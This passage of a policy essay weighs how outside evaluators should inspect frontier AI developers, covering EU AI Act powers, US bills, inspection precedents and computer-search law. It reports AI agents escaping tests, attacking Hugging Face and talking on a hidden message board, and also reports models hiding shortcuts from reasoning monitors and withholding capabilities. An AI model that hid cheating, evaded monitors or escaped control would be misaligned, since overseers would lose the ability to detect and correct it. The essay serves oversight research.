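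The February build serves as a comparison, because extra training can teach a model a new skill as well as uncover one it already had. Suppose training on the 200 examples raises the February build's score from 61 to 68 and the release build's from 38 to 70. The release build gains 32 points and the February build gains 7, a difference of 25. This exceeds the threshold of 15, so the evaluator reports a hidden capability. If the release build had reached only 48, the difference would have been 3 and the evaluator would have reported nothing.

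Even the larger gain would not prove that the model withheld the skill on purpose, since safety training might have suppressed it. The chains of thought and the probes might help answer that question, so clauses 4 and 5 allow them.

Suppose one of the developer's security reports mentions, in passing, a failed test for help with biological weapons. Under clause 11, the evaluator can note the page and tell the approver, but cannot open the folder on biological weapons. The developer cannot delete it either. A supporter of standing access would still find this maddening, because the approver's three-day deadline shortens the wait but does not remove it.

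### What EU law already requires

The closest existing law is the European Union's AI Act, which gives the European Commission two powers to examine general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. The Commission's AI Office does most of this work. Under Article 91 the Commission can ask a developer for documents and other information. Under Article 92 the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do it.

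The European Commission's *Article 91*, the official text of the first power, requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The information must be either documentation the Act already obliges the developer to keep or information needed to assess compliance.

The second power reaches further and has narrower grounds. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which advises on the Act. It may do so to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks", meaning dangers on the scale of the whole Union. A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office may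 choose to talk to the developer about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access.

Article 92 mentions only access through an API (an interface through which software can query the model) and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Under the implementing rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may explicitly include the weights, the servers that host the model, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, and every level of access that the developer's employees have. But each decision must specify the technical means, components and conditions of access. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* gives 10 August 2026 as the regulation's date of entry into force.

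EU law therefore allows employee-level access without granting standing access, since the Commission must state a purpose each time. Several parts of a full authorisation are still missing:

| Search warrant | Scoped authorisation | Articles 91 and 92 and the implementing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Place | System, version and kinds of record | Model concerned, with means and components of access |
| Things sought | Evidence that would answer the question | Information required (Article 91) or purpose of access (Article 92) |
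| Probable cause | Stated reason | Reasons required for access to a model |
| Oath | Signed statement | None, though outside experts must declare their interests |
| Magistrate | Independent approver | None: the Commission approves its own requests |
| Inventory | Log of queries and findings | None required |
| No equivalent in the Fourth Amendment | End date | Deadline for giving access, but no general limit on how long it lasts |

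The provisions also leave open how specific a purpose must be. A purpose such as "to investigate the risk of cyberattacks" might be enough, and it would cover much of a modern model. BSA complained that the draft rules did not tie the extent of access to the stated purpose, and asked that access be limited to what was "necessary and proportionate". The final rules require access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is looser. But CCIA Europe (2026), another trade association, pointed out that Article 78 of the Act already limits the AI Office's requests to data it strictly needs.

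Logging caused the sharpest disagreement. The draft let the Commission require developers to disable and remove any logging that could track the evaluation. BSA objected that developers could then never verify that the Commission had used its access only for the stated purpose. CCIA Europe added that developers need logs to meet the Act's own cybersecurity rules. Uuk supported the power, arguing that a developer that can watch the tests can adapt its model to pass them.

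Both sides describe a real danger. The final rules drop the word "remove" and allow the Commission to have logging disabled only as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. But they do not require the Commission to keep its own log, so a court might later have no record to compare with the stated purpose. A log held by a third party until the tests were over, as in the Larch 3 example, would address both concerns.

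The Commission has used the first power but, as far as the public record shows, not yet the second. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, under the heading "Simple request for information". The requests went to more than 30 developers, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), and covered safety and security as well as copyright and transparency. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a developer that refuses access to a model also risks a fine.

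In October the Commission sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after models from both companies had broken out of tests and attacked outside organisations. Its questions were fairly specific and included how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that formal proceedings might open that month or in January. The Commission said that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents that happened during testing.

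The AI Office has also begun to consider longer inspections. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites experts to a workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluators. Its questions cover how to define the scope of an assessment, expand it midway and resolve disputes about it. The Larch 3 authorisation provides an extension procedure and an approver for the last two. An evaluator who stays for months would need both far more often than one who stays for five weeks.

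### Whether approvals cause delay

Opponents of scoped authorisations object that a dangerous model could cause harm while inspectors wait for approval. If approval took five working days, it would add a fifth to the 25 days of the Larch 3 audit. Outside evaluators had access to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for less than a week, so the same wait would have lasted at least as long as their access.

Much of this delay is avoidable. An evaluator usually knows the question and the methods before the final build exists, so the approver can review the application early and add the version number later. Standard forms would also help. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators and companies already spend time negotiating terms, and that shared standards and a dedicated company contact would reduce that time.

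Emergency action also doesn't have to wait for an inspection to finish. Under the EU's implementing rules, the Commission can order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only prima facie evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage. Clause 10 of the Larch 3 authorisation lets an evaluator act first and report within hours.

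The Commission's pace also suggests that approval is a small part of the problem. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July, and the Commission was still reading replies in December, even though it doesn't need outside permission to request access. Staffing may explain some of this delay. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the AI Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. An approver would also need skilled staff, and might have to hire from the same limited supply.

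The objection is strongest when one answer leads to another question. An evaluator who needed six extensions in a row, at three working days each, would spend 18 of the 25 days waiting for decisions. The approver could reduce this by approving likely follow-ups in advance, for example by allowing a second round of training if the first gives an unclear result. For follow-ups the evaluator can't predict, the choice is between accepting the wait and writing a broader scope at the start, and a scope broad enough to avoid every wait would be close to standing access.

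## The case for standing access

Supporters of standing access start from the problem that inspectors who must give a reason need facts that the company holds and can choose not to share. In the hypothetical Larch 3 case, the reason for inspecting was a pair of scores from the developer's own tests. An evaluator who had never seen those scores would have had no reason to apply.

Anthropic's reports on its models run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Outside reviews can have the same weakness. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) says that METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks relied mainly on the company's responses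 to a list of assumptions, and much less on the underlying evidence. The paper also cites Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had proper risk registers and incident policies before its 2017 data breach but had left known security holes open. An inspector allowed to review only the policies would probably have found no problem.

Findings also go out of date. Companies in most industries audit their high-risk areas once a year. According to figures used by Gomez and colleagues, frontier developers release a major model about every 110 days, so three more would appear before the next annual audit. The threats change just as fast. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that criminals using its model for cyberattacks still closely directed the work. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which the AI did most of the work.

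Some dangers arise before there is a finished model to inspect. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's own staff are using it. The fault may also lie in the company's procedures, such as monitoring that doesn't cover every system, and an outsider would have to know about a procedure before asking to see it.

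A stated question also gives the company time to prepare. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected the official laboratory test, which follows a fixed pattern of speeds, and ran the full emissions controls only during the test. Researchers exposed the cheating by driving the cars on ordinary roads. They had expected to find that American diesels were clean, so they could not have sworn to a suspicion of fraud.

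Purpose-limited authorisations could address some of these arguments. Police do not announce a search warrant before they arrive, and an approver could likewise keep an authorisation secret until the evaluator's accounts open. The researchers who tested the diesels had no suspicion, but they wanted to know how much the cars polluted on the road, and an authorisation could have stated that question. The case for standing access is stronger for faults that no one has thought to ask about. An evaluator with standing access might come across such a fault while reading something else and could follow it up straight away.

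### Amodei's proposal

The most prominent call for standing access came from Amodei (2026), the head of a company that would be subject to it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he proposed that AI companies slow the growth of their models' abilities so that safety work can keep up. As a first step, every frontier company would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them.

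Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. The argument is good, because a company that broke such a promise would do so during training, and an evaluator who arrived at release would find out too late. He also thinks there is little time. AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and he fears that within six to twelve months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. If he is right about the speed, the danger could develop entirely between two annual inspections.

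Anthropic immediately committed to this step and has since given METR staff this kind of access. It describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Amodei also wants governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes embedded evaluators one of five principles for legislation.

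### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei's precedent is banking. A federal statute, 12 U.S.C. 481, requires the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, to have each bank examined as often as the Comptroller thinks necessary, even if nobody suspects it of anything. The examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, teams of examiners work all year round.

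Examiners must give the Comptroller a full and detailed report on the bank's condition, and they commit a crime if they reveal borrowers' names without permission. Even this very broad right of access therefore comes with a limit on how examiners may use what they learn.

Nuclear inspection is closer to what AI evaluators want. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at working power plants. Under 10 CFR 50.70, the operator must open its records, premises and activities to them and provide a rent-free office where nobody can watch or overhear them. Residents get "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is almost the phrase Amodei uses. The rule also bars plant staff from telling colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

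Under the nuclear rule, inspectors must go through the plant's security and radiation checks, and their right of access covers only what relates to the licence and serves the purposes of nuclear law. These limits don't change from day to day, and an inspector doesn't need new permission to open a particular cabinet.

Banks and nuclear plants accept inspection as a condition of charters and licences that the government can revoke. US developers need no licence to train a frontier model, so a statute would have to create a duty to accept inspection. Whether the Constitution would allow such a statute is a separate question.

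The other big difference is that bank supervisors can order a bank to drop a line of business, limit its growth, replace its managers or, in extreme cases, close, while Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, made this point in a CNBC interview, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026) reports in Chinese. Karpf (2026) makes the same objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that bank regulators have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

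Hill and Karpf are right that a report alone may change nothing, so the bank comparison supports a right to inspect only if that right is part of a larger system in which someone can act on what the inspectors find. Their objection does not count against standing access, however, because an evaluator with a narrow authorisation and no enforcement power would be even weaker.

### The company's own auditors

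Companies already give broad access to their internal auditors, who check whether the company's controls work and report to its board so that the managers they examine cannot overrule them. Gomez and colleagues describe unrestricted access to internal information as part of the design of internal audit. Listed companies, financial firms and public bodies all use internal audit, so a developer can hardly argue that such access is unworkable in a large organisation.

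Auditors with unrestricted access still work from a plan, which the board approves. It usually covers the next twelve months and lists the areas they will review and the reasons. They can also make unscheduled reviews after an incident. The plan determines how they spend their time, but nobody can refuse them access.

The comparison is weak in one respect because internal auditors work for the company. The secrets they learn stay inside it, whereas an outside evaluator may inspect a competitor next month. Gomez and colleagues expect AI developers to need extra protection even for internal audit, and they consider options such as giving auditors different levels of access and having them read sensitive material in secure rooms.

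### A randomised trial in California

Good evidence on whether inspections help is rare, because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. If the places they visit have more accidents afterwards, this may only mean that the inspectors chose dangerous places. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (*Science*, 2012).

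California's workplace safety agency chose some businesses in high-injury industries at random for inspection. Levine and his colleagues compared 409 businesses inspected between 1996 and 2006 with 409 similar businesses that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates at the inspected businesses fell by 9.4 percent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no detectable effect on jobs, sales or business survival.

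The study supports one part of the case for standing access, because inspectors who had no particular suspicion about a business still made it safer. A rule that required suspicion first would have prevented some of that benefit. But the study compares inspection with no inspection, so it doesn't show whether open-ended inspections work better than those with a stated scope, or whether resident inspectors do more good than visiting ones. Workplace hazards such as an unguarded saw are also much easier to recognise than a fault in a model's activations.

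The agency also used a neutral plan to select businesses, listing the dangerous industries and then choosing at random which businesses to visit. An official with a grudge, like Ware, could not have used such a plan to pick a target. The trial therefore supports inspections without suspicion more strongly than inspections at an official's whim.

There are too few frontier developers for a lottery between companies to make much sense, but an evaluator could randomly choose which models, training runs or weeks of internal logs to examine. The developer couldn't predict the choice and would have less reason to fear that a personal grudge was behind it.

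### Two bills in Congress

Two bills before the US Congress show what standing access might look like in law. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organisation, a private assessor with a federal licence. The organisation would continuously assess whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks and report at least every six months.

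Section 5(e) of the bill requires the developer to give the verifier "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else "reasonably necessary" for its assessments and monitoring. The developer may set security and confidentiality rules if they are reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier's report must describe any material limit on its scope, access or information. This last duty may prove the most useful, because a developer that withheld records could expect the verifier to report it.

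This counts as standing access, but only on a limited subject. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic only if it involves a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and in which the model has helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight or escaped control. The ibuprofen answer would not qualify. The bill also names nobody who can quickly settle what is "reasonably necessary". If the developer refused a request, the verifier could refer the matter to the Attorney General, who could ask a court for an order and a fine of up to $1 million a day.

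The official *Section-by-Section Summary* makes the right sound broader. It refers to access to unredacted materials, records and assessments "at any time" and leaves out the words "reasonably necessary". In section 5 of the bill, "at any time" describes a new Commerce Department official's power to order an extra assessment. Under the bill, a developer that received a request on Monday and opened the files on Thursday might well have given "timely" access, but it would have had three days to prepare. If the sponsors want what the summary describes, they will need to amend the bill.

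Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but the order would have to describe "with reasonable particularity" the conduct or circumstances behind the danger. The sponsors thus ask for more precision from an official suspending a model than from a verifier inspecting one, which makes sense if inspection does much less harm than suspension. The Fable 5 order, which came without a published legal basis, shows why they might have wanted suspension orders to be specific.

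The second bill goes further. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in autumn 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes its main terms, which differ from those of the FRONTIER Act in several ways:

| | FRONTIER Act | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act |
|---|---|---|
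| Developers covered | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Any whose model took more than 10^26 operations to train |
| Inspector | Private verifier that the developer retains | Department of Energy |
| Material | Whatever is reasonably necessary for the assessment | Code, training data, weights, details of the architecture and other technical material needed for evaluation |
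| Release of a model | Allowed unless the Secretary of Commerce steps in | Banned unless the developer is complying |
| Fine | Up to $1 million per violation per day | At least $1 million a day |

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would settle in advance whether an inspector needs the weights. But it would let a government department collect the weights of every frontier model, which is what critics of standing access fear most. The same department would have to draw up options for government control, possibly including nationalisation, if its tests suggested that superintelligence was likely, so a company might reasonably wonder whether it was handing over its weights for an inspection or for a takeover.

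Neither approach is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that six representatives from both parties introduced the House bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees the same day, and LegiScan lists no action since.

### When inspectors get too close

An inspector who spends years inside a company may come to see things its way. The inspector eats lunch with the staff, depends on them for explanations and may hope to work there one day. Economists call it regulatory capture when a regulator ends up serving the firms it is supposed to control. Hill accepts that bank supervisors failed to prevent major collapses and that critics have often accused them of being too close to the banks.

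At Wells Fargo, for example, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened possibly millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The scandal became public in 2016. The Comptroller's office had examiners at the bank throughout, and its own 2017 review found that they had known since 2010 about some 700 whistleblower complaints concerning the sales incentives. The examiners raised the complaints with a senior executive, but the review found no record that they had investigated the cause.

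Regulators have some ways to keep inspectors independent. A senior bank examiner who leaves the government must wait a year before working for a bank they examined, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long limited how many years a resident inspector can stay at one plant. Anthropic holds that AI evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. It would also revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified turned out to be unsafe, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

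These remedies may not be enough for AI. Few people have the skills to inspect a frontier model, and the companies they inspect are their most obvious future employers. Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would also choose its own verifier, so a verifier that wanted to keep its client would have a reason to be lenient. The verifier would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a disaster. Hill sees the same danger in Amodei's plan. She thinks the arrangement looks much like an internal compliance department if the company picks the evaluators, controls what they can see and can ignore their conclusions.

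Supporters of standing access can reply that narrow authorisations do not prevent capture. An evaluator who needs the company's agreement for every new inquiry has a strong reason to stay on good terms with it, while a resident evaluator with a legal right to be there can risk displeasing it. This argument holds for voluntary scoped agreements such as OpenAI's. It is weaker when an independent approver authorises inquiries, because the evaluator then does not need to please the company.

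In the Wells Fargo case, the examiners had seen the complaints and let the matter drop, so lack of access was not the problem. A written question with a deadline for the answer would have made the matter harder to drop. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a similar approach for AI. Evaluators would have the same access as employees, but they would focus on the developer's specific safety claims and try to verify or disprove each one in a public report. They could still look wherever they liked, but readers could see which claims they had checked and which they had not.

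## The case for broad access with limits on use

Supporters of the middle position would let inspectors look widely but restrict how they use what they find. In the ibuprofen case, the inspector could count the bad answers in users' conversations but could not report a user who mentioned buying prescription drugs abroad. The idea comes mainly from the law on computer searches, where police looking for one file usually have to look at many others.

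### Searching a computer for one thing

Police carrying out a computer warrant normally take the whole machine, then search it for the evidence the warrant describes. Orin Kerr, a law professor at Stanford, worried in *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (2015) that this made computer warrants resemble general warrants, since officers could use whatever they saw during the search. He proposed letting officers take and view everything, because they may have no other way to find all the evidence. But they could not use "nonresponsive" data, meaning anything the warrant does not describe, except in an emergency. He reasons that the seizure continues for as long as police keep the data. The warrant justifies keeping the extra files only as a step towards finding the files it describes, so the seizure becomes unreasonable once officers use the extra files for something else.

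The alternative is for a judge to set rules for the search in advance. Kerr had already argued against this in *Ex Ante Regulation of Computer Search and Seizure* (2010). He thought courts would end up arguing about whether police had followed the rules and would never work out what makes a computer search reasonable. Paul Ohm, another law professor, defended the judges' rules in a reply, *Massive Hard Drives, General Warrants, and the Power of Magistrate Judges*.

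The two approaches can also work together. The Vermont Supreme Court's *In re Appeal of Application for Search Warrant* (2012) concerned ten conditions that a judge had attached to one warrant. The court struck out a ban on relying on evidence of other crimes in plain view and left the rest in place. One of the remaining conditions required people separate from the investigators to examine the computer, so that the investigators would see only relevant material.

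The fullest test of Kerr's proposal came in the Oregon Supreme Court's *State v. Mansor* (2018). Kaliq Mansor called 911 in June 2011 because his 11-week-old son had stopped breathing, and the baby later died. Mansor told a detective that he had searched online for advice in the 15 minutes before the call. Police obtained a warrant for his computers, and a forensic laboratory compiled more than 360,000 internet records going back to 2005, six years before the child was born. The searches from those 15 minutes fit Mansor's account. But the older records included searches about abusing a baby, and the prosecutor used those searches to help convict him of murder.

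The judges upheld the warrant but read it as covering only Mansor's internet searches on 12 June, the day of the call. His lawyers had wanted to limit the police to particular parts of the computer, like rooms in a house. The judges refused, partly because information moves easily from one place on a computer to another. They accepted that examiners would see material outside the warrant, but barred the state from using it at trial unless an exception applied. They then reversed the convictions.

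Kerr welcomed the ruling but found the result hard to accept. In *Oregon Supreme Court Adopts Use Restrictions on Nonresponsive Data for Computer Warrants* (The Volokh Conspiracy), he pointed out that police probably had grounds for a much broader warrant, which would have made all the evidence admissible. A use limit is therefore only as strict as the purpose it allows, and a company that limits the use of its monitoring records to "safety and business purposes" has ruled out very little.

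Oregon's judges still require the warrant to describe what police are looking for. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *State v. Turay* (2023), a phone warrant listed nine categories of information, and both sides accepted that some were too vague. So the middle position still requires a stated purpose, although that purpose matters mainly after the search.

The Oregon rule can hinder prosecutions for serious crimes. In *State v. Serrano* (2023), the state's Court of Appeals sided with the defendant on six counts, two of them for first-degree rape, because the investigation behind them had grown out of a search of his phone that no warrant authorised. In *Search Warrants for Digital Speech*, Folberg (2020) pointed out that such limits may also conflict with prosecutors' duty to disclose evidence that helps the defence, since looking for it may require the kind of exhaustive search the limits are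 meant to discourage. Oregon's supreme court appears to be the only one to have adopted Kerr's rule, and *Mansor* does not bind federal courts because it rests on the state constitution.

A strict version would make little sense for AI safety. An evaluator looking for hacking skills who found that a model helped people make nerve agents would have to keep quiet about it. It would be better to limit uses by kind. An evaluator could use any finding to make a model safer, but not to help a competitor, prosecute a user or discipline an employee.

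### Approving a whole programme

Kerr's rule still assumes a warrant for one search. Two other law professors, Daphna Renan of Harvard and Christopher Slobogin of Vanderbilt, are more concerned with continuous surveillance that covers people nobody suspects. In *The Fourth Amendment as Administrative Governance* (2016), Renan argues that courts look at one search at a time and so miss the effects of a programme as a whole, including what agencies later do with the information. Her remedy draws on administrative law. Overseers and courts would review a programme's rules at the start and again as the programme changed.

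Slobogin calls such searches "panvasive". In *Policing as Administration* (2016), he argues that police should have to follow the same kind of process for them that other agencies follow when they regulate. A legislature would authorise the programme, the police would publish reasoned rules for it and apply them evenly, and courts could review the result. The Supreme Court accepted a related idea for housing inspections in *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), which allowed a plan for a whole area to replace evidence about each house.

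Renan's and Slobogin's approach suits any continuous inspection, though neither was writing about AI models. An approver would review the programme at the outset and then at fixed intervals. The application would state which systems the programme covers, what it looks for, who sees the results, how long records are kept and which uses are prohibited. Once the programme was approved, nobody would need permission for each inspection. Applying the rules evenly also protects against inspections motivated by grudges, as the neutral selection of businesses did in the California trial.

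The weakness is that one approval covers a whole programme. If the approver makes a mistake in the programme's rules, it affects every record the programme collects until the next review, whereas a mistake in a scoped authorisation affects one inspection.

### A developer's own monitors

The case for broad access with limits on use is clearest for a developer's own monitoring, which cannot wait for someone to approve each inspection. During the July breach, agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The approver in the Larch 3 example had three working days to decide on an extension. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find something worrying. If the staff on call for the most serious alerts cannot rule out a real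 problem within another 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity.

Monitoring can run continuously and still have a limited purpose. OpenAI's monitors check the models' reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour such as deception, cheating, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security. They may have to read everything an agent writes to find it, but that gives the company no safety reason to use the same transcripts to rank its engineers by how much code they produce.

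OpenAI's experience also shows the danger of monitoring too little. Its agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the attack had affected its own data. It did not find evidence that the attackers were its own agents until 20 July. Forlini (2026) concluded in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company's monitoring had been inadequate. OpenAI had been reading the reasoning of its internal coding agents but had focused much less on research work, including the kind of test from which these agents escaped. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

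Better coverage would have solved only part of the problem, because staff had already received warnings. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and decided that the test could continue. On 5 July, they discovered that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software server, and they took it offline. Two days later, the cybersecurity tests resumed.

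Information also failed to reach the people who needed it. Around 26 May, one team saw an agent using an improvised message board where agents left notes for one another, but in early July the incident-response leaders did not know the board existed. A strict rule against sharing monitoring evidence between teams could make this kind of failure more likely, so it needs an exception for warnings of danger.

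### Keeping the evidence out of training

When a monitor catches a model cheating, the model's chain of thought provides many examples that developers could penalise to train it to stop. This training could instead teach the model to keep cheating without mentioning it.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, the model used terms associated with cheating 61 percent less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

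Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also cites Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for the finding that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26 percent over the run. If the shortcuts themselves increased by that much, every 1,000 at the start became 1,260 at the end, and the number left unmentioned in the model's reasoning rose from 112 to about 459. Someone who relied on that reasoning to find shortcuts would have missed about four times as many by the end, while seeing far less talk of cheating.

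The run was small and did not contribute to any production model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But Google could compare it with a similar run in which the process that set the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

OpenAI researchers had seen the same danger earlier. *CoT Monitoring* (2025) found that reading a model's reasoning could catch far more cheating than watching only its actions and outputs. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training reward, light training produced more capable and better-behaved models, but under heavier training the models learned to hide their intentions.

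Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, explains the incentive to cheat. To use invented numbers, suppose a model earns 1 point for completing a task and loses 2 when a monitor catches it breaking a rule. It completes the task 40 percent of the time if it behaves and 90 percent of the time if it cheats. If the monitor catches a fifth of the cheating, good behaviour earns 0.4 points on average and cheating earns 0.5. If the monitor caught half, cheating would average minus 0.1. But further training can teach the model to evade the monitor, which could restore the advantage of cheating. Baum concludes that better monitors help but do not remove the problem.

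A developer can still act on what its monitors find. Models often cheat because a task is impossible or a test has a loophole, and engineers can fix either without penalising anything the model wrote. OpenAI reports patching the vast majority of the cheats it has observed. A developer can also stop a training run or discard the model. But if it discards one model after another until its monitors find nothing, the model it keeps may be the one that hides its cheating best.

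Developers have not agreed on a common rule. Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning. After the breach, OpenAI planned wider use of "alignment reward models", which discourage bad behaviour during training. Its technical report describes no rule for keeping these reward models separate from the evidence its monitors collect.

### Rules a company could adopt

A ban on reuse in training is one of several limits a company could place on its own monitoring. The second column gives illustrative examples.

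| Limit | Example of a rule | Documented practice |
|---|---|---|
| No reuse in training | Staff may use monitoring evidence to fix a task or stop a run, but not to score the model's reasoning | Google does not penalise written reasoning |
| Separate teams | The people who review transcripts do not train the model, but can warn anyone of a danger | No separation described at OpenAI, which alerts both security and research staff |
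| Logged access | Software records who opened each transcript and why | No published rule apparent |
| Retention period | The company deletes transcripts after a year unless an investigation needs them | Published for customers' chats, but apparently not for internal agents |
| No use in personnel matters | Managers may not use transcripts in performance reviews | No published rule apparent |

Only the first limit has clear public support from a frontier developer, and the developer's public commitment is narrower than a ban on all reuse. Companies may have internal rules on the other limits, but outsiders cannot hold them to unpublished rules.

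The right retention period is difficult to choose. After the breach, OpenAI reviewed millions of records of past training and test runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that led to the main model involved. It also traced the first file that agents had left on the internal server to 20 April, three months before it understood what had happened. If OpenAI had deleted these records after 30 days, it would have lost everything from before 20 June, including the agents' first messages to each other. Keeping them for a year would have been long enough in this case, but would also have left many more transcripts for someone to misuse.

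The personnel rule matters because transcripts from internal coding agents also show what engineers asked the agents to do. An engineer who expected a manager to read the transcripts might switch to a tool that nobody monitors. The company would then have less information about its staff and its models. The rule would still need an exception for serious misconduct, such as an employee telling an agent to disable the monitors.

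### Whether the limits would hold

Critics object that once inspectors hold information, such as users' conversations, they can only promise not to misuse it. Compliance with use limits is hard to verify, critics argue, and the limits themselves can easily be relaxed later.

A use limit is easier to enforce in a criminal trial, because the prosecutor has to present the evidence in court. The defence can then ask the judge to exclude it, as Mansor's lawyers did. Misuse inside a company may leave no trace. A manager who reads that an engineer keeps asking an agent for help with simple tasks can deny her a promotion and give another reason.

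The case of Stavros Ganias, an accountant, shows how information collected for one purpose can later be used for another. Investigators copied his hard drives in 2003 while looking into two of his clients. The government kept the copies and searched them in 2006 under a new warrant to build a tax case against Ganias. A federal appeals panel ruled in 2014 that keeping and reusing the files had violated the Fourth Amendment. But in 2016 the full court upheld his conviction because the agents had relied on the second warrant in good faith. It did not decide whether the government should have kept the copies.

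Programme-level approval has had similar problems. Under Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a special court approves general rules for collecting foreigners' communications rather than individual targets. The rules also limit when the FBI may search the collected messages for information about Americans. A court opinion released in 2023 recorded more than 278,000 improper FBI searches, including some about protesters and political donors. Logging searches did not prevent this abuse, but the Justice Department found violations by auditing the logs, and without them the court might never have learned how widespread the abuse was.

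Some limits on AI monitoring would be easier to verify than others. The code for a training run shows which signals affect the reward, so an outside evaluator could check whether the monitors' evidence is one of them. Developers need such checks even when they intend to follow the rule, since Google's penalty affected the model's reasoning by accident. A ban on using transcripts in personnel decisions is harder to check, because no code records why a manager denied someone a promotion. For that rule, it would be safer to limit access by keeping managers away from the transcripts.

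A company could make its rules harder to relax by publishing them and giving an outsider a veto over new uses of old records. It would still need Kerr's exception for emergencies, and managers who wanted the records for another purpose would be tempted to claim an emergency. The company could discourage this by requiring them to report each emergency use to the outsider within 12 hours, as the Larch 3 authorisation does for emergency searches.

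## Does the US Constitution require a stated scope?

The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so it does not limit how a company monitors its own models. Unless the company consents or there is an emergency, the limits of a government inspection normally have to come from a warrant, a statute or a written demand that the company can challenge, not from the inspector's own judgment. But the inspector needs no evidence of wrongdoing, and the limits can be much looser than those in the Larch 3 authorisation.

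These rules come from cases about flats, warehouses, quarries and hotels. No court appears to have applied them to a frontier model, so any answer for AI is an argument by analogy. Legal scholars have also paid the question little attention. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) surveys the constitutional risks of AI regulation, including free speech and due process, but has no section on searches.

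### Warrants without suspicion

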